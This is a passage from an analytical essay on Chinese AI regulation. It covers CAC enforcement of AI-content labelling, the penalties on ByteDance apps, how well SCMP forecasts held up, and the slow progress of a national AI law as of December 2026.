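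Engadget repeated the SCMP's mistaken claim that watermarks go in the metadata. Tom's Hardware wrote that the platforms reserved the right to delete unlabelled posts, but RedNote had talked about adding the missing labels.

#### The enforcement that followed

Less than three months later, in November 2025, the CAC summoned the operators of a group of mobile apps over poor labelling of AI content and gave them deadlines to fix the problems. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported that regulators also removed apps from stores or shut them down.

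Regulators followed with a larger action in February 2026, penalising 13,421 accounts and removing more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). Some accounts had invented incidents or impersonated public figures. Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026), written for MLex, reports that the content had appeared on platforms including Weibo, Douyin and WeChat. All three had announced labelling measures in the days around 1 September, when the rules took effect.

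A lot of unlabelled material had clearly got onto these platforms, but that doesn't make those announcements false. The platforms had promised tools and checks, and the penalties applied to users' accounts. The figures also don't include the total amount of AI content on these platforms, so half a million items could be a large share of it or a tiny one.

On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance services had failed to label AI content effectively. Jiang Chenglong (2026), in *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps*, identified them as the video editor Jianying (known abroad as CapCut), the character-chat app Catbox and the image and video generator Jimeng (Dreamina).

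The CAC found breaches of the Cybersecurity Law as well as the generative AI and labelling rules, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Including the law probably mattered, since the Labelling Measures set no fines of their own. *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026), a Xinhua story in China Daily, listed inquiries, correction orders, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of these measures.

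ByteDance, which also owns Douyin, was breaking the labelling rules elsewhere nearly eight months after Douyin had publicly embraced the new labels. The April case doesn't directly disprove Douyin's September statement, because the case concerned tools that make AI content and the statement concerned posts that users upload.

It is unclear how closely the SCMP followed these three actions. Someone who read only the September stories would overestimate compliance.

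Later enforcement totals are larger but less specific to labels. Li Hongyang's *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the CAC announced penalties against more than 98,000 accounts for several violations, including missing AI labels and news posts with no source. In September the CAC said that a campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.61 million items and dealt with over 49,000 accounts. The notice, carried in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), sorted its example cases into seven types, such as fake disaster scenes and face-swapped celebrities, but none of the types was simply a failure to label.

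The same notice praised platforms and chatbots, including Alibaba's Taobao and Qwen, for improving their controls. The CAC has an interest in presenting its campaigns as successful, so its statements also need outside checks.

### Announcements and compliance

The reports on Apple and the first chatbots are more reliable than the reports on labels, mainly because outsiders could see what had happened. They could check whether an app was in Apple's store, and on 31 August 2023 people in China could download Ernie Bot and try it. Approvals have since become easier to check because of the CAC's list and the filing numbers that apps must display.

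One announcement can show that a platform has adopted a labelling policy, and perhaps added a button, but not how well it labels an enormous number of posts over time. The company is writing partly for the CAC, with a deadline approaching, so it would probably publish much the same statement whether its detection system caught nearly all unlabelled videos or hardly any.

A newspaper could test some of this itself. The most revealing test would be to strip the metadata from AI-made clips, upload them without a declaration and count how many the platform flags, but the uploader would be breaking the labelling rules. Checking the tools is easier. A reporter can export a video from Jianying or Jimeng, look for the visible label and check the file for the "AIGC" field.

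## Reports that rest on experts and officials, and the plans for a national AI law

The SCMP has also run articles on AI rules that rest mainly on what people told its reporters or on a columnist's own analysis. Readers can't check these against an official text or an app store. Two from 2023 contain forecasts that can now be compared with what happened.

### The April 2023 feature

The first is a long feature that the SCMP published soon after the CAC released its draft rules for chatbots. The Star carries it in full. The reporters wrote near the top that "analysts" expected China's AI sector to "dance with shackles on", but the only person they quoted using the phrase was Chen Daoyin, a political scientist who used to teach in Shanghai.

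In one passage, several officials told the paper anonymously that AI's power had shocked the government, which was increasingly worried about challenges to its governance and especially about security. The reporters didn't quote them directly or give their number, rank or ministry. Anonymity makes sense, since a Chinese official who talks to a Hong Kong newspaper without permission is taking a risk. But a reader can't tell whether these officials worked on AI rules, or whether they were describing internal discussions or their own impressions.

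The next sentence of the feature contains a stronger claim from Alfred Wu, an academic at the National University of Singapore, that Beijing's top concern was challenges to the regime. A hurried reader could easily attribute this claim to the officials.

The officials' claims were modest, and later public statements are consistent with them. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive AI risk control system to be set up soon. His statement makes the 2023 account more believable, though it can't confirm what particular officials knew three years earlier.

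The named scholars made forecasts, which are easier to test:

- **Wu** expected more rules. He was right, but this was a safe forecast about a regulator that had issued two sets of AI rules in under two years and had just drafted a third.
- **Zeng Liaoyuan**, an engineer at a university in Chengdu, expected Beijing to put sensitive keywords and topics off limits. This was half right, since the 2025 testing standard also fails a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.
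- **Chen** expected regulators to make both training data and output follow the party's line. This was the most specific forecast and it held up best, as the standard tests both for content such as subversion.

The scholars didn't need inside knowledge to say this, because the April draft already required "socialist core values" and they were mostly extrapolating from a policy the CAC had published. The feature is good evidence of how informed people read the draft at the time, but weaker evidence of what leaders privately thought.

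### Zhou Xin's column

The other piece, *What will happen when China's strict online censorship comes up against AI-generated content?*, is an opinion column by Zhou from July 2023, a week after the CAC published the softer final version of the rules. Zhou wrote that it was "not hard to imagine" heated debates and intensive lobbying behind the changes.

Lobbying is plausible. The Carnegie study of the origins of China's earlier AI rules found that Chinese companies had influenced their wording, and companies had obvious reasons to fight a draft that required chatbots to be truthful at all times. But the CAC could also have softened the text because its own experts pointed out that nobody could comply with it. Zhou clearly worded the claim about lobbying as a guess, so the column isn't proof of it.

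Zhou also predicted that models serving Chinese users would be less competitive than ChatGPT and Google's Bard if they could draw only on approved sites or on content inside the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

That condition was never fully met, because the final Measures require training data to come from lawful sources but don't confine developers to Chinese websites. The success of Chinese models since then therefore doesn't refute Zhou's forecast, which was about models trained under a tighter restriction.

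By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only some months behind the best American ones. A spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, said in July 2026 that Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to the technology site TMTPost. That figure may overstate their use, since the agency promotes the industry and one developer can download the same model many times, but the models plainly have users abroad. This counts against another of Zhou's warnings, that China would raise "zoo babies", presumably meaning companies too sheltered to survive outside.

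Censorship may still have made the models worse. Nobody can observe what the same engineers would have built without it, and their skill and ample funding could have made up for the harm. Many of the benchmarks that rank models test coding and mathematics, which political controls hardly affect, so a model can score well on them and still give a useless answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

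Regulation also burdens companies in ways that a model's scores wouldn't show. Companies spend money and time on testing and filing, and some small ones may never have applied. Developers abroad can avoid the screening built into the Chinese app by downloading the model itself.

A researcher could measure how much the controls weaken a model by comparing its performance before and after its makers trained it to pass the political tests. Without such a comparison, the strength of Chinese models shows only that the controls didn't stop companies from catching up most of the way.

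### A draft law on a waiting list

Wu predicted more rules but did not specify what kind. Everything the CAC has issued on AI ranks below a law. Since 2023 the government has repeatedly announced plans for an AI law, and journalists have often made these plans sound further along than they were.

The State Council drafts many of China's bills and submits them to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC). The State Council's yearly plan sorts bills into those it intends to submit that year and those it is only preparing to submit.

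In June 2023, Feng's *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023* reported in the SCMP that the State Council's plan included submitting a draft AI law. Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) said more firmly that the draft would go to the Standing Committee that year. The annex to the plan, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, supports neither report. It lists 17 bills for submission, each with the ministry responsible for drafting it. The AI law is in the other group, among many bills listed without a ministry. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) came closest to the annex, reporting that the plan included "preparing a draft".

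Bills in the preparatory group can still become law. The national development planning law was also in the group in 2023. By 2025 it was first among the bills for submission, and the legislature passed it in March 2026. At least eight other bills from the 2023 group, including revisions to the prison and road traffic laws, had also moved up by 2025.

The AI law went the other way. The State Council's *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位*, the annex for 2025, has no draft AI law in either group.

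| Year | What the State Council planned for AI |
|---|---|
| 2023 | A draft AI law, among the bills it was preparing to submit |
| 2024 | The same |
| 2025 | To "promote the legislative work for AI development", with no draft AI law in either group |
| 2026 | To "accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI" |

### The scholars' drafts

*Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) describes how two groups of academics published competing proposals after the 2023 plan, without waiting for the government. Neither proposal has legal force.

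A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, released a "model law" in August 2023. Kwan Yee Ng and Jason Zhou edited an English translation for Concordia AI. The model law centred on a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI. A company would need a government permit to develop or offer anything on the list, and would only have to register everything else. For AI on the list, this would be stricter than the CAC's filing system, because it would cover research as well as public services.

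A group of legal scholars led by Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun wrote the other draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which came out in March 2024. They put more work into liability, setting out when a developer, provider or user would have to answer for misuse of an AI tool. They reserved the strictest safety duties for "critical AI", such as systems in essential infrastructure.

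Their draft also included an exemption that would let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, so an illustrator whose drawings ended up in a training set would usually have no claim. The draft also protects works that people make with AI's help, including any the illustrator makes.

Scholars wrote this text, but it is easy to mistake for a government bill. Its title is that of a Chinese law, with "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars" in brackets, and the introduction to the English translation calls it "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law". Zhang more modestly told the Global Times that it gives directions for future legislation. Scholars were still offering alternatives in October 2026, when a group at Zhejiang University released its own draft.

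### An AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The Standing Committee put AI into national law in October 2025 by adding an article on it to the Cybersecurity Law, which it was already amending. The committee's spokesman, Wang Xiang, described the proposal on 23 October, according to An's report for the business outlet Yicai, *China to Update Cybersecurity Law to Keep Pace With AI Boom*. It covered support for basic research and AI infrastructure, as well as ethical standards and safety supervision. The committee passed the amendment on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

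The article sets out what the state will support and strengthen. It doesn't give AI companies specific duties or settle who pays when an AI system causes harm, so it can't replace the law the scholars were trying to write. But it gives regulators a sentence in a national law to cite when they issue further AI rules.

### The SCMP's "first time" in May 2026

On 11 May 2026 the State Council and the Standing Committee both released their plans for the year. The following week, Phoebe Zhang opened her SCMP report *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean for future of technology?* by writing that China had confirmed "for the first time" that it was drawing up a "comprehensive law" on AI.

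This is wrong if read as a claim about whether China planned an AI law. The State Council had listed a draft AI law in 2023 and 2024, and the SCMP itself had reported the 2023 listing. The older plans were in one way more definite, because they named a particular bill.

Later in the article, Phoebe Zhang made a narrower and much better supported claim, that the authorities had never described planned AI legislation in such detail. The State Council promised faster work on rules for data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) gives the same list. The 2025 line had been vague, so the new detail was newsworthy.

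The phrase "comprehensive law" is also slightly stronger than the State Council's term, "comprehensive legislation", because the Chinese word for legislation, *lifa*, can mean either a single law or lawmaking in general. Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, used the same term that month when he promised to speed up research on it, according to Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times. In July the planning agency removed some of the doubt by promising to speed up "the AI law". In November one of its officials, Wang Ruomeng, spoke of "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation, alongside separate laws on data, computing power and algorithms, Caixin reported.

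Phoebe Zhang also wrote that AI legislation was on the legislature's list of items "to be reviewed", as in the two previous years. That wording is too strong for 2026. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills continuing from earlier years and 19 due for a first reading, none of them about AI. AI appears at the end of a third, preparatory group, as a subject alongside online abuse and farm support. The committee asks the bodies concerned to proceed with research and drafting, and will schedule a review "as circumstances allow".

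### One broad law, or small and fast rules

The delay may be deliberate. On 3 June 2026 the CAC's legal bureau published an explanation of its new rules on human-like AI. Trivium China's *CAC pursues "small, fast, flexible" approach to AI regulation* (2026) noted that the bureau again argued for this approach, in which regulators write a short set of rules for each problem as it appears.

The CAC's record is the best argument for it. Within three months, the agency dropped its demand that chatbots produce only true statements. If the legislature had put that demand into a law, companies would have faced an impossible duty until lawmakers amended it. A law written that year would probably also have focused on chatbots and been of little use for regulating AI agents that browse and buy things for their users.

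Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and Dai Xin of Peking University add that AI's risks differ too much between industries for a single law to address them all precisely. In interview excerpts published by China Daily as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they recommend starting with sector rules and moving to a national law when conditions are right, a process that would draw on experience from court cases, pilot schemes and local laws. Outlook, a magazine published by Xinhua, likewise described local AI laws in October 2026 as exploratory steps toward national rules. The legislature has also been working on sector rules, and the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that it reviewed in August has a chapter on autonomous vehicles.

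Supporters of one broad law start with the limits of agency rules, which carry small penalties and which courts don't have to apply. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, the CAC can order the company to fix the model, but only a law can settle basic questions of civil liability, such as whether the injured person should sue the company that runs the app or the one that built the model.

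Angela Zhang (2024) argued in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that China's present AI rules offer little protection to the public and do more to help the industry, partly by signalling the government's support. If she is right, more rules of the same kind won't help the public much. A law might, but legislators who want to promote AI could write it to suit the industry too.

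Zhi and Dai concede an important part of this case. They want the requirements on algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment moved into higher-ranking legislation "when appropriate", to make them easier to enforce. Wu Zeng praised small, quick lawmaking and promised comprehensive legislation at the same press conference. So the disagreement is mostly about timing, specifically whether anyone can yet write general duties that will still make sense in five years.

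Liability looks like the strongest reason not to delay a national AI law. New kinds of models change the question of who pays for harm less than they change testing methods, and the CAC can't settle that question by issuing more rules. A short law that covered liability and enforcement powers and left the technical details to the regulator would keep most of the speed that the CAC values.

### No bill by December 2026

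No official draft of an AI law had reached the NPC Standing Committee by early December 2026. The committee met three times after the May plans came out. Xinhua's *China's top legislature convenes standing committee session* (2026) covers the bills reviewed in June and Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) covers those reviewed in August, and neither mentions an AI bill. Xinhua reported that at the session that ended on 6 November, lawmakers approved an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization. The agreement creates an international body and is not a law for Chinese companies.

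These news reports may omit minor bills, but they would be unlikely to omit China's first AI law. Caixin also confirmed on 4 November that the country still had no national law specifically on AI, and Wang Ruomeng had promised the day before to speed up the work.

The legislature doesn't seem to be causing the delay, since its Standing Committee gave a law against cross-border corruption its first reading in August and passed it in November. An AI law could move as fast once there was a bill, but the State Council has to agree on one first. The most recent promises came from the planning agency, whose job includes promoting the industry, rather than from the CAC. If that agency plays a large part in the drafting, the law may favour development more than the CAC's rules do, but this is speculation until someone publishes a text.
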